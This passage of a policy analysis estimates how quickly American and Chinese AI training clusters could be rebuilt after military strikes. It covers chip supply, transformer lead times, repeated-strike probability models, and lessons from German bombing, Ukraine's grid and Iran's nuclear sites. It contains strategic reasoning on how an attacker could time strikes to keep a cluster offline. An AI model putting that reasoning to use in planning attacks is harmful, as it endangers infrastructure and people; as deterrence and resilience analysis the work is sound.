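Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 implies that smugglers brought enough chips into China to replace the example cluster about every two months. But the cluster's owner would struggle to get that whole supply. Much of the trade reported in 2024 was in lots of a few dozen to a few hundred chips, while a training cluster needs many matching servers and network parts. Nvidia also wouldn't service smuggled hardware. The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggled chips make up 22% of China's advanced computing power in 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's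 back door to Nvidia chips*. Even before the latest restrictions, it expected that share to fall to 7% by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

**Renting abroad.** Many of the data centers that Chinese companies rent from are in Southeast Asia, and a strike on a cluster in China would leave them intact. ChinaTalk doubts that they are suitable for large training runs because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The delay seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the accelerators in a run mostly exchange data with one another inside the site. Chinese rules on sending data abroad could matter more.

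American policy is now a bigger threat to this option. On 19 November the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to ship advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centers as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work between sites. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which is about 1% of the destroyed cluster.

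Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that some distributors go further and refuse to supply anyone who rents computing power to Chinese businesses. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, has abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia.

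Chinese companies may still be able to rent accelerators inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that selling chips to a company operating in the country isn't an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The November rule covers exports, reexports and transfers, so it may not apply to such sales. But a Chinese project would take a large risk by relying on American data centers during a conflict with the United States.

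### Transformers, grid connections and buildings

Ascend clusters need a lot of power for the computing they provide. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks and draws roughly 560 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 260 of these systems, which would fill more than 4,000 racks and draw about 150 MW. At the Argonne allowance of 1.5 MVA per megawatt, the cluster would need 225 MVA of transformers. Five 50 MVA units would cover that, with a sixth as a spare. The 77,000 H200s would need only about 100 MW.

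A Chinese owner has several advantages in getting this equipment. Two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, run nearly all of the country's transmission network and buy transformers to common specifications. Factories can therefore repeat designs, and a unit meant for one substation is more likely to fit another. China is also the largest producer of the special steel used in transformer cores. After a strike, the government could order manufacturers to delay exports, including those that Knuhtsen and colleagues say are relieving shortages in the United States.

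For planning, it is reasonable to assume that 50 MVA transformers and medium-voltage switchgear would take 6 to 12 months, though this is not a survey average like Wood Mackenzie's for the United States. The largest units could take longer because Chinese manufacturers have long bought some tap changers and bushings for the highest voltages from abroad, and sanctions could interrupt deliveries.

Electricity is less likely to be scarce. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to about a third of total US capacity, although most of it was wind and solar, which generate intermittently. Local grids can be short of capacity, especially around the biggest cities.

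China can also build quickly. Tesla broke ground on its Shanghai factory in January 2019 and had it ready for production about ten months later. Local officials gave the project unusual support, but they would probably do the same to help rebuild a cluster that the government considered vital. However, a car factory doesn't need the dense power and liquid cooling of an AI cluster.

### Would China wait for chips and the United States for power?

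The table compares replacement times for a one-gigawatt American site and the much smaller Chinese cluster. The accelerator times are based on each owner getting a quarter of the leading supplier's output.

| Item | American owner | Chinese owner |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | About 5 months | 4 to 16 months |
| Main transformers | 29 months on average | 6 to 12 months (assumed) |
| New building after a total loss | 12 to 19 months | 10 to 15 months (assumed) |

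The hypothesis is well supported for the United States, because the average wait for transformers there is several times as long as the wait for accelerators.

For a Chinese cluster of 100,000 accelerators, it is less certain which part would take longest to replace, because the ranges for chips, power equipment and the building overlap. If Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, the building or the power equipment would take longest. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM at the 2026 rate, the wait for chips would grow to about 31 months, clearly the longest of the three.

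The hypothesis is much stronger for a larger cluster. Even on Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei would need five years to replace a cluster as powerful as Colossus 2 if it devoted a quarter of its output to the task, which is longer than any plausible delay in Chinese transformer deliveries. All the H200s in Hong Kong would cover only a little over half of the loss.

Each country could also delay the other's rebuilding. The United States can restrict chips, and China can withhold electrical equipment and critical minerals. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a state could slow a rival's recovery through its supply chains. However, the stockpile in Hong Kong shows how a policy change in Beijing could weaken the American restrictions.

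### Reassigning the existing fleet

A Chinese project could avoid much of the wait for new chips by taking over accelerators that are already running. The example cluster is about 4% of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts inside China. ChinaTalk's count of 910Cs and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 add up to about 1.1 million, so replacing the cluster's 100,000 chips would take about 9% of them.

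Some existing computing capacity may be easy to free. More than 30 Chinese cities are developing AI computing centers, and the central government has encouraged them to build somewhat ahead of demand, according to *China's AI compute centers* by Sinolytics. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. That figure is probably out of date. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, said in October 2026 that the company couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and the price of H200 servers also suggests a shortage.

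The owner could move surviving or new accelerators into underused centers, which already have power and cooling, instead of waiting for a new building. But many of the centers in western China were built for ordinary computing and storage, so their halls might need new power distribution and cooling.

China's government has strong powers to reassign computing capacity. Under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, it can requisition civilian property after declaring a mobilization, but it must pay compensation. It may not need to requisition computing centers, because state-owned companies run many of them. Officials also have a lot of influence over private companies. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek how many H200s they might be allowed to buy, and that officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips for serving users.

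The technical problems are harder to solve by order. China's fleet includes several generations of Nvidia chips and accelerators from at least ten Chinese companies, many of them in small clusters. DeepSeek's failed training run on Huawei's chips in 2025 shows how hard it can be to move between chip families. The software has improved since then, and DeepSeek recently released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use, according to ServerNews. A project already training on Ascends would have a much easier move, particularly if it could take over complete CloudMatrix systems.

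Suppose the government assigns the project 50,000 matching 910Cs after two months, and the replacement cluster opens after twelve. If the run is too long to finish on the substitute hardware, the earlier formula gives a setback of

$$S = 0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 2 = 7\text{ months}$$

If all 100,000 replacement accelerators were available after two months, the setback would be only two months, provided they worked together as well as the old ones had. Other Chinese companies would bear most of the loss, and they already have little computing power to spare. For example, Zhipu AI's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November, but Reuters reported that the new American restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later.

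## Rebuilding under the threat of further strikes

An owner who rebuilds a destroyed cluster while the conflict continues may lose the replacement too. Amazon's Bahrain region, for example, came under attack again while still recovering. The threat of another strike makes a long rebuild much riskier than a short one and affects where the owner should build.

### The chance of finishing before the next strike

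Suppose that rebuilding takes $T$ months and strikes arrive at random, at an average rate of $r$ a month. The chance that the owner finishes before the next strike is

$$P = e^{-rT}$$

If every strike destroys all the work so far and the owner starts again, the average time until the cluster is finished is

$$E = \frac{e^{rT}-1}{r}$$

| Strikes per month | Chance of finishing a 12-month rebuild untouched | Average time to finish it | Chance for a 24-month rebuild | Average time to finish it |
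|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 79% | 14 months | 62% | 31 months |
| 0.05 | 55% | 16 months | 30% | 46 months |
| 0.10 | 30% | 23 months | 9% | 100 months |

At 0.05 strikes a month, or one every 20 months, doubling the rebuilding time nearly triples the average wait. Spare equipment is therefore worth more under the threat of further strikes. In the earlier worked example, spare transformers, switchgear and generators cut recovery from 25 months to 15. At this strike rate, they would cut the average wait from about 50 months to 22, provided the owner had a new set after each strike.

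The formula overstates the risk while most of the equipment is still on order, because a strike on the site can't destroy a transformer that is still in the factory. In the same example, without spares, the owner could delay the building repairs by ten months and still finish in 25 months. Only 14 of those months would involve work on the site, so the chance of finishing without a strike damaging the work would rise from 29% to 50%. If the accelerators arrived last, most of the owner's money would be at risk for only the final few months.

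Suppose a 24-month rebuild opens in stages, with five equal halls ready after 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 months. At 0.05 strikes a month, the first hall has a 67% chance of opening before a strike, compared with 30% for the last. Assuming the first strike would end all work, the owner completes an average of 3.3 months' worth of full-capacity training in those two years. An owner who opened every hall at the end would complete none in that time. Training already done survives a strike if the checkpoints are stored elsewhere.

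Staging helps even more if each strike destroys only the hall under construction. Building five halls at 4.8 months each would then take 27 months on average, instead of 46. This is a best case, since an attacker would probably prefer to hit the finished halls.

The model's biggest weakness is that it assumes strikes are random, and real strikes aren't. If random strikes average one a year, a 12-month rebuild has a 37% chance of finishing without being hit. An attacker who strikes just as often, but waits each time until the cluster is almost ready, can stop it from ever opening.

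The attacker may also stop. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the conflict is over and a 50% chance that strikes continue at 0.1 a month. The average rate is still 0.05, but the chance of finishing a 24-month rebuild is 55%, compared with 30% if the rate were certain to be 0.05. A planner should therefore estimate the chance that the conflict continues separately from the rate of strikes if it does.

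### German ball bearings and synthetic oil

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) examined German factories and records as the Second World War ended, and found that two industries had fared very differently under repeated bombing.

About half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants around Schweinfurt. American bombers attacked them on 17 August 1943, and output in September was 35% of its earlier level. A second raid in October did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months. Germany gave one official unlimited priority over workers and materials, and began to disperse production. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing, and factories drew on large stocks. The machines had also survived much better than the buildings. Despite further raids, output was back to its old level by autumn 1944, and investigators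 found that the attacks had no measurable effect on essential war production.

Germany's synthetic oil plants were too large and complex to disperse easily. Bombers began to attack them in May 1944 and came back as crews repaired them. Output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September, although Germany used as many as 350,000 people to repair, rebuild and disperse the plants. The largest plant, Leuna, was repeatedly bombed and repaired.

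| Attacks on Leuna in 1944 | Time until production restarted | Output reached before the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | About 10 days | Partial |
| 28 May | 6 days | 75% of capacity |
| 7 July | 2 days | 53% |
| 20 July | 3 days | 35% |
| 28 July to 7 October (seven attacks) | 11 weeks from the first of them | Unknown |

Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. Its repair crews worked quickly, but the bombers returned before the plant was back at full production. It took 22 attacks and 6,552 bomber flights to keep output that low.

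A single raid in June 1943 closed the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls for a month, and the plant needed seven months to return to full production. In 1944 it lost much of its output because bombers had knocked out the oil plants that supplied its gas. The owner of several small AI clusters could suffer a similar loss if the clusters all relied on the same power supply.

Dispersal explains only part of the difference between bearings and oil. By mid-1944 the Allies had many more bombers, and German fighters could no longer stop them. The Allies dropped more bombs on Leuna than on the entire ball-bearing industry. The four-month pause in the raids probably helped Schweinfurt at least as much as dispersal did.

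Like Leuna, an AI cluster works less well when it is divided. But Leuna's crews could restart production within days by repairing what was left, while a cluster's owner may have to wait months for new parts. An attacker would therefore need to strike less often to keep the cluster down.

### Ukraine's electricity grid

Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity system since 2022, so Ukraine has had to work under fire to replace the same kinds of equipment that a data center needs. Komersant's *Two months of silence and no electricity* reports that Russia had carried out nine massive attacks in its latest campaign by 26 December 2025, one every 10 to 15 days. Shelling damaged an average of 60 transformers a month. This count includes damaged units as well as destroyed ones, so not all of them necessarily needed replacing.

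Under the simple model, attacks this frequent would leave almost no chance of completing a year-long repair. Ukraine still restored a lot of capacity because each attack damaged only part of a system spread across the country. The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Denys Shmyhal* (2026) reported on 5 March that Russia had damaged more than 9 gigawatts of generating capacity since October and that crews had partly restored 3.5 gigawatts. By 4 April the restored total was 4 gigawatts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine restores nearly half of power generation wiped out by Russia* (2026).

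Over those six months, Russia damaged about 1.5 gigawatts a month and Ukraine restored less than 0.7, so the power system lost capacity even though repairs were fast. *Racing against the next winter* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, describes the system as significantly weakened but not paralysed.

Kyiv Post's *Let There Be Light* (2026) describes crews taking equipment from other power plants and searching Europe for transformers. In a briefing for Media Center Ukraine (2025), the energy analyst Oleksandr Kharchenko said that consumers would notice an improvement within days of an attack, but full recovery would take months. Crews sometimes had to wait for mine clearance before starting work.

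Ukraine waits about a year for a new transformer from abroad, compared with six to eight months in peacetime, according to Switchgear Magazine's *Ukraine requires millions for grid repairs*. Russia has destroyed or occupied many of the Ukrainian factories that used to make them. By January 2026 energy companies had no power transformers left in reserve, according to the Ostrobothnia Chamber of Commerce's *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). People appealing for aid have reason to stress shortages, but the claim is plausible after months of losses.

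Foreign donations have helped Ukraine, though no public total of the transformers it has received seems to exist. Donated units have to fit the grid. Lithuania's grid operator was able to send a large transformer from its own network in the winter of 2022–23 because both countries inherited 330-kilovolt lines from the Soviet Union. Donors are much less likely to have a spare that fits a data center's custom design.

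**Protective structures.** By January 2026, after two years of construction, Ukraine's restoration agency had finished protecting 46 facilities at 22 substations. Its head said that attacks had destroyed no transformers at these sites, despite as many as 12 direct drone hits in a day (NV, *Ukraine secures dozens of power substations, plans protection for 120 more*, 2026). He was speaking to donors who help pay for the work, but Kharchenko also found that protected equipment fared much better. The structures can shield key components but not a whole substation.

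Ukraine has also put one substation in an underground bunker and is building a second, each costing tens of millions of dollars, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine moves its power grid underground to shield it from Russian attacks* (2026). Such bunkers are too expensive for much of Ukraine's grid, but one would add less than 1% to the cost of a 500 MW cluster with $20 billion of accelerators.

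### Iran's nuclear sites

Iran has done little to repair the large nuclear plants that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. It has put more effort into underground and heavily protected sites.

| Site | Visible work | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz and Fordow enrichment plants | Filling of craters, but no significant repairs | November 2025 |
| Esfahan, above ground | Some road clearing and fencing | November 2025 |
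| Esfahan tunnels | Rebuilding and protection of one entrance | November 2025 |
| Karaj centrifuge factory | Repairs after a 2021 attack, none after the 2025 attack | November 2025 |
| Taleghan 2, a military site | Rebuilding after 2024, and more repairs after a 2026 strike | July 2026 |
| Pickaxe Mountain tunnels | Continued construction, with record road activity | August 2026 |

Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso studied satellite images of Natanz for *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites Five Months After the 12-Day War*. They found that workers had spread at least 19 chillers around the complex, probably to protect them from another attack. CSIS, an American think tank, reported that the strikes on Natanz had destroyed transformers and generators.

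Iran's Taleghan 2 shows that a site rebuilt and fortified in place can be damaged again. Israel reportedly struck it in October 2024, and images from 6 November already showed apparent reconstruction (L'Orient Today, *Satellite images show Iran repairing and fortifying sites amid US tensions*). By mid-January 2026, a concrete shell covered most of the new facility, and Iran had added anti-aircraft guns nearby (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, *Imagery Update*, 2026). Israel struck the site again in the 2026 war (Ynet, *IDF strikes Iranian site tied to past nuclear weapons work*, 2026), and by early July repairs were under way once more (Outlook India, *Is Iran Rebuilding Its Nuclear Programme After US Strikes*).

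Natanz doesn't show that an enrichment plant takes more than a year to rebuild. Iran faces sanctions on the equipment it needs, and it may see no point in repairing a plant that its enemies would bomb again. It could also be working out of satellite view. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) could neither confirm nor refute an Israeli claim that Iran had moved centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain.

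Inspectors can't settle the question either. Since June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency has had access to only one Iranian facility, the Bushehr power plant, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran says inspections can't resume while the United States threatens more attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The threat is meant to stop Iran from rebuilding, but it has also made it harder to check whether Iran is rebuilding.

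The strikes seem to have damaged Iran's plants more than its ability to build a bomb. Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need three to six months to build one. They then raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, and had not changed it by May 2026, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). Iran probably still had its stock of highly enriched uranium. Similarly, an AI project that loses a cluster but still has its trained models keeps much of what it has achieved.

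### Where and how to rebuild

The owner can reduce the rebuilding time, the rate of successful strikes or the damage from each strike. Most choices improve one of these and make another worse.

| Choice | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild in place | The land and perhaps the grid connection are ready | The attacker already knows the site |
| Move | Strikes may be less likely | A new grid connection can take years |
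| Divide among smaller sites | Each strike destroys less | Training runs more slowly over long links |
| Bury or protect | Equipment may survive a strike | Construction takes longer and costs more |
| Defend | Fewer strikes get through | The owner depends on its government |
| Wait for a settlement | Little new equipment is at risk | The project loses time |

Suppose rebuilding in place takes 15 months with 0.05 strikes a month, while building on a new site takes 36 months with 0.01. The new site has a 70% chance of being finished without a strike, against 47% for the old one. But rebuilding in place is faster on average, taking 22 months instead of 43, even including the times a strike forces the owner to start again. With these invented figures, moving is faster on average only if the old site would be struck more than about once every eight months. Moving is much more attractive if the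 owner can find a building elsewhere that already has power.

Dividing the cluster also lets the operator use smaller power transformers, which may arrive a year sooner than the largest ones. The sites should have separate power supplies so that they don't fail together, as the German rubber and oil plants did. Dividing the cluster suits reinforcement learning better than earlier stages of training.

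Protecting a few items that take years to replace is probably more practical than protecting a whole campus. Ukraine's experience suggests that owners can protect transformers better than Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA expects. Goldman quotes him as seeing little that owners can do to harden data centers against bombs and drones, which may be true of the halls. Ukraine's protective structures took two years to build, so an owner would do best to start before any strike.

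The evidence on active defense is mixed. German fighters and guns gave Schweinfurt a four-month pause in the bombing, but Leuna had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe and still lost most of its output. A company can't normally run its own air defenses, so it would have to persuade its government to use scarce weapons to protect a data center instead of a city or an air base.

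Putting off construction delays the reopening less if the owner orders equipment immediately. The average American buyer waits 29 months for a power transformer, and a new building takes 12 to 19 months, so the owner could put off construction for at least ten months without delaying the opening. If it orders a transformer design that works at several sites, it can also decide later where to build. Meanwhile, it should move any surviving equipment to storage elsewhere.

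### Insurers and investors after the Gulf strikes

According to Goldman, data center insurance has become much more expensive since the strikes in the Gulf, and some owners can't get it at all. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some clients were reconsidering their projects and that some insurers would not take on certain risks. Even insured companies have to bear part of the risk. Neither insurers nor brokers seem to have published premiums for the Gulf.

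A 1% yearly chance of losing $20 billion of equipment would cost an insurer $200 million a year on average, before its expenses and profit. At 0.05 strikes a month, the chance of at least one strike in a year is 45%, and the average cost would be about $9 billion. Few owners would pay a premium that high, and few insurers would want the risk, since one attack could destroy several insured sites. A government that wanted the cluster rebuilt might have to cover the loss.

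Investors face a similar problem over a longer period. If a data center takes five years to earn back its cost, a strike rate of 0.01 a month leaves a 55% chance of avoiding a strike in that time. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026) argues that Gulf states can no longer present themselves as geopolitically stable, and notes that Iran has threatened OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in the UAE.

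Yet building in the Gulf has continued. Gulf governments are wealthy and want these projects for strategic reasons, so they can keep paying when private investors hesitate. Companies may also be finishing projects they have already paid for. The strikes could still reduce investment in projects that have not started.

### Whether an attacker would keep coming back

Repeated strikes strengthen the case for deterrence because they can turn a delay of months into one of years. But the attacker has to be willing to continue. If a cluster takes a year to rebuild and the attacker wants to keep it down for four years, the attacker needs three more strikes after the first, each just before the cluster reopens. If its government has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of approving each one, the chance that it approves all three is about 51%. If rebuilding took two years, one more strike would be enough.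 Slow replacement therefore helps the attacker because each strike keeps the cluster down for longer and the attacker has to take the risk of striking fewer times.

The attacker's public support and military stocks may run out first. CSIS considers bombing Iran every few months unsustainable and thinks only a verifiable agreement could bring a lasting solution. In November 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said economic pressure on Iran was so great that military action was no longer needed. These cases also involve a much weaker opponent than the United States or China. Either country could strike back at the attacker's data centers or other targets, and the conflict could become nuclear.

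Delaney expects fear of escalation to strongly restrain China, especially if the United States has promised to retaliate. The United States might also continue its work in hardened or scattered data centers, although building them would give China time to catch up. Delaney estimates a 60% chance, roughly, that the United States would back down if China feared an American superintelligence and was prepared to attack. Combined with the chances of those two conditions, this gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

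Delaney notes that attacks on American AI sites would seem less far-fetched if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. In that case, the attacker would have less to lose by striking again, and the owner would have more reason to rebuild elsewhere.

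## From months of lost capacity to delay in AI progress

The owner of a destroyed cluster may need two or three years to replace it, but the country would lose much less time because it has other clusters and installs more accelerators every month. The deterrence debate is mostly about the country's delay, which depends on how much of its capacity a strike destroys and how quickly new installations make up for the loss.

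### One cluster, three kinds of damage

The table combines the lead times from earlier sections for a one-gigawatt training cluster in the United States under two hypothetical owners, one unprepared and one prepared. The unprepared owner has no spares and no second site, places its orders at the back of the queue, and gets 5 to 10% of Nvidia's output. The prepared owner keeps spare transformers, breakers and switchgear away from the site, can move training to matching accelerators elsewhere, and gets a quarter of Nvidia's output by redirecting its own orders and those of other customers. All the ranges are planning estimates.

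| What the owner loses | Owner | Restart time | Parity time | What sets the parity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substation only | Unprepared | 3 to 11 weeks | 19 to 50 months | High-voltage transformers or breakers |
| Substation only | Prepared | 5 to 10 days | 2 to 6 months | Moving and installing the stored transformers |
| Halls and accelerators, but not the grid connection | Unprepared | 3 to 11 weeks | 15 to 29 months | Accelerators, or the building if they arrive early |
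| Halls and accelerators, but not the grid connection | Prepared | 5 to 10 days | 15 to 24 months | The building |
| Everything | Unprepared | 3 to 11 weeks | 22 to 55 months | High-voltage transformers |
| Everything | Prepared | 5 to 10 days | 15 to 24 months | The building |

An unprepared owner who loses everything waits 18 to 48 months for large transformers. Assembling them on site then takes one or two months, commissioning the halls two or three, and installing and testing the racks another one or two. Adding these steps to the average power transformer wait of 29 months gives a parity time of about 34 months.

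Restart time is the same for all three kinds of damage because it depends on the capacity the owner has or can rent elsewhere. Spares save the most time when the halls survive, because even a prepared owner has to wait for construction if the halls are destroyed.

An unprepared owner who has lost only the substation could also use gas turbines. A one-gigawatt site needs about 1,400 MW at its peak, and xAI took just over ten months to bring that much trailer-mounted capacity to Southaven. The owner could therefore reach parity in about a year if a pipeline could deliver roughly 340 million cubic feet of gas a day.

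Restarting quickly doesn't help much if the substitute hardware provides little capacity. Suppose the unprepared owner loses everything, rents 20% of the lost capacity after two months and rebuilds after 34 months. For a long project, the earlier formula gives a setback of 0.8 × 34 + 0.2 × 2, or about 28 months. If the prepared owner has 60% of the lost capacity at a second site after a week and rebuilds after 20 months, its setback is about 8 months. The second site alone would cut the unprepared owner's setback to about 14 months. The spares and redirected deliveries alone would cut it to about 16 months, by shortening the rebuild to 20 months.

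### From one owner to the whole country

A cluster of this size has only about 3% of the American fleet's computing power, but losing it could matter if the leading project was using it.

The national delay then depends on how far behind the next laboratory is. If the leading American laboratory lost 14 months and another was three months behind it, the country's best model would arrive about three months late. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had roughly similar amounts of computing power at the end of 2025, so another laboratory could probably take the lead fairly soon. The country would lose the full 14 months only if no other laboratory was within 14 months of the leader, for example because the government had concentrated its most advanced work at one site.

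### How growth makes up for lost computing

A simple formula shows what happens after a larger loss. Let $C_0$ be the country's computing capacity on the day of the strike. Without a strike, it would double every $d$ months. If the strike destroys a fraction $f$ and new accelerators keep arriving as planned, the capacity after $t$ months is

$$C(t) = C_0\left(2^{t/d} - f\right)$$

It returns to $C_0$ when $2^{t/d} = 1 + f$, which happens after

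$$t = d \times \log_2(1+f)$$

With a doubling time of 10 months, the country regains its old level 1.4 months after losing 10% of its capacity, or 9.3 months after losing 90%.

The old level is a low standard, since the country would have kept growing without the strike. A stricter measure is the lag, which is how many months earlier the country would have reached its current capacity if there had been no strike:

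$$L(t) = -d \times \log_2\left(1 - f \times 2^{-t/d}\right)$$

After a 90% loss, with the same 10-month doubling time, the lag starts at about 33 months and falls to 3.7 months after 20 months. It shrinks even though the country never replaces the destroyed accelerators, because they would have made up a smaller share of the larger fleet.

A doubling time of ten months is probably a little too long for current conditions. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a recent year, which implies a doubling time of about 8.7 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses six months, but that is an assumption about one laboratory during a period of very fast progress. The paper also cites a six-month doubling time for the computing used to train models, which has grown faster than the installed fleet. For a national fleet, 8.7 months seems better,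 although American growth may differ from the world average.

| Share destroyed | Months to regain the old level | Lag at first (months) | Lag after 12 months | Lag after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 28.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

The lag compares capacity at one moment, but training a model takes a certain total amount of computing. On the same assumptions, the longest setback to any milestone that depends on the country's total computing is

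$$S_{\max} = -d \times \log_2\left(1 - \frac{f}{e}\right)$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. For a 90% loss, this comes to five months. It applies to a milestone that was 7.5 months away, which the country would now reach after about 12.5. Nearer and more distant milestones slip by less. A 3% loss costs the country about four days at most.

These results treat the country's computing as one pool that any project can use. They also compare a country only with its own earlier plans, while a rival would care about the balance between the two countries. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts American computing power at ten times China's and estimates that this gives the United States a lead of one to two years. At that ratio, a 90% loss would immediately bring the United States down to China's level. If both countries then added the capacity they had planned before the strike,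 enough to double their pre-strike fleets in 8.7 months, the United States would again have more than five times China's capacity within nine months.

### A 2026 simulation of attacks on AI computing

A simulation published in 2026 adds software progress and the chip supply to this kind of calculation. It starts from the "effective compute" needed to train a model at a chosen level, such as superintelligence, and estimates how long an attack would delay a country in reaching that level. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, so a method that halves the computing a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of accelerators.

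The simulation uses a forecast of world computing capacity and Epoch AI's data on existing clusters for its hardware inputs. In the simulation, China has about 14% of world capacity, falling to 9% by the time of the attack as the United States restricts imports, smuggling and rentals. For software, it uses a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more computing leads to better algorithms. It compares three levels of attack.

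| Level | What the country loses | Effect on AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 50 to 90% of its installed computing, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal | Most of its supply of new chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long |
| Medium | Installed computing and chip supply together | A similar peak delay, but also effective late in development |
| Maximal | The same, plus 90% of new computing every month | A much longer delay |

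Losing installed computing matters little in the simulation because, as the formula shows, most of the computing a country will have in two years does not exist yet. Losing the chip supply stops that growth, so the country can't make up the loss by adding new computing.

It is hard to judge how long such a loss would last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* gives three to five years as the typical time to build a chip plant. The damaged plants in Taiwan and Japan recovered much faster, so the simulation's long delays depend on factories being beyond repair.

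The simulation's summary gives a rough delay of one to five years, while its conclusion says that no attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years. Both can be right, because losing the chip supply delays a country more when its most important models are still years away. By the last year, it has already installed most of the chips it needs. This is a problem for deterrence because a government would have the best evidence of danger when an attack on the chip supply would cause the least delay.

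### Giving the surviving computing to one project

The defending government can shorten the delay by taking over computing from other users. In the simulation, one project gets 90% of the country's surviving computing and 90% of everything built afterwards. The project then stops serving customers and uses all its computing for research. Together, these steps nearly cancel out the delay caused by the medium attack.

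At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If all its machines were in the United States, they made up about 15% of the computing power running there. The simulation assumes that a leading laboratory uses 37% of its computing power to serve customers and the other 63% for research.

| | Before the attack | After a 90% loss, with 90% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| National computing | 100 | 10 |
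| Leading project's share | 15 | 9 |
| Used for research | 9.5 | 9 |
| Left for everyone else | 85 | 1 |

The project keeps almost as much computing for research as before, while everyone else loses nearly all of theirs. If the country lost only its supply of new chips, the project could get 90 units for research instead of 9.5. With its usual share, the project would have needed more than two years to reach that level at the recent growth rate. In that case, the attack could speed up the leading project, at least for a time. The simulation's author also considers this possible.

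In practice, the offset would be smaller and take longer. The simulation transfers the computing in the same month as the attack, but moving a run to other machines can take weeks or months. The surviving accelerators would probably be of mixed types and at scattered sites. If they worked at half the usual efficiency, the project in the table would have the equivalent of 4.5 units instead of 9. The government would also need the legal power to take computing from banks, hospitals and ordinary businesses, and it might prefer to keep some of those services running.

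### If construction does not continue on schedule

The growth formula and the simulation's results for installed computing both assume that a country keeps building as planned. This assumption matters more than the size of the initial loss. If all construction stopped for $h$ months and then resumed at its old pace, every later lag would be $h$ months longer:

$$L = h - d \times \log_2\left(1 - f \times 2^{-(t-h)/d}\right)$$

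If a strike destroyed 3% of national capacity but stopped construction for six months, then a year after work resumed the country would be 6.1 months behind. If the strike destroyed 90% without stopping construction, the country would be 5.3 months behind after a year. A small attack that frightened investors into halting construction could therefore cause a longer delay than a very large one that did not.

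Investors and insurers might well hold back after an attack. The simulation's author expects private construction to be discouraged, and says the results apply to a government determined to pay to keep the original schedule. The Gulf strikes made insurance much more expensive, but building there continued. A complete halt in a country as large as the United States seems unlikely, especially if the government offered to cover losses. A partial slowdown is more plausible, because repairs and new construction would need the same power equipment, builders and engineers.

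Even without an attack, developers often miss their schedules. Song and colleagues report construction delays around the world, with new data center projects taking up to 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, so an American company could not count on moving its planned growth there quickly.

A halt might not cause a permanent lag. Chip factories could keep running and stockpile accelerators, which owners could install quickly once the data halls were ready. Recovery would then depend for some time on power equipment and construction workers, as it does for a single site.

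### How software progress affects the delay

An attack on data centers destroys hardware but leaves existing algorithms and most researchers' knowledge intact. Researchers test new ideas by running experiments, so losing computing probably slows software progress too. If they could keep improving algorithms at the same pace with very little computing, a project would need fewer accelerators each month, and the attack would delay AI progress less.

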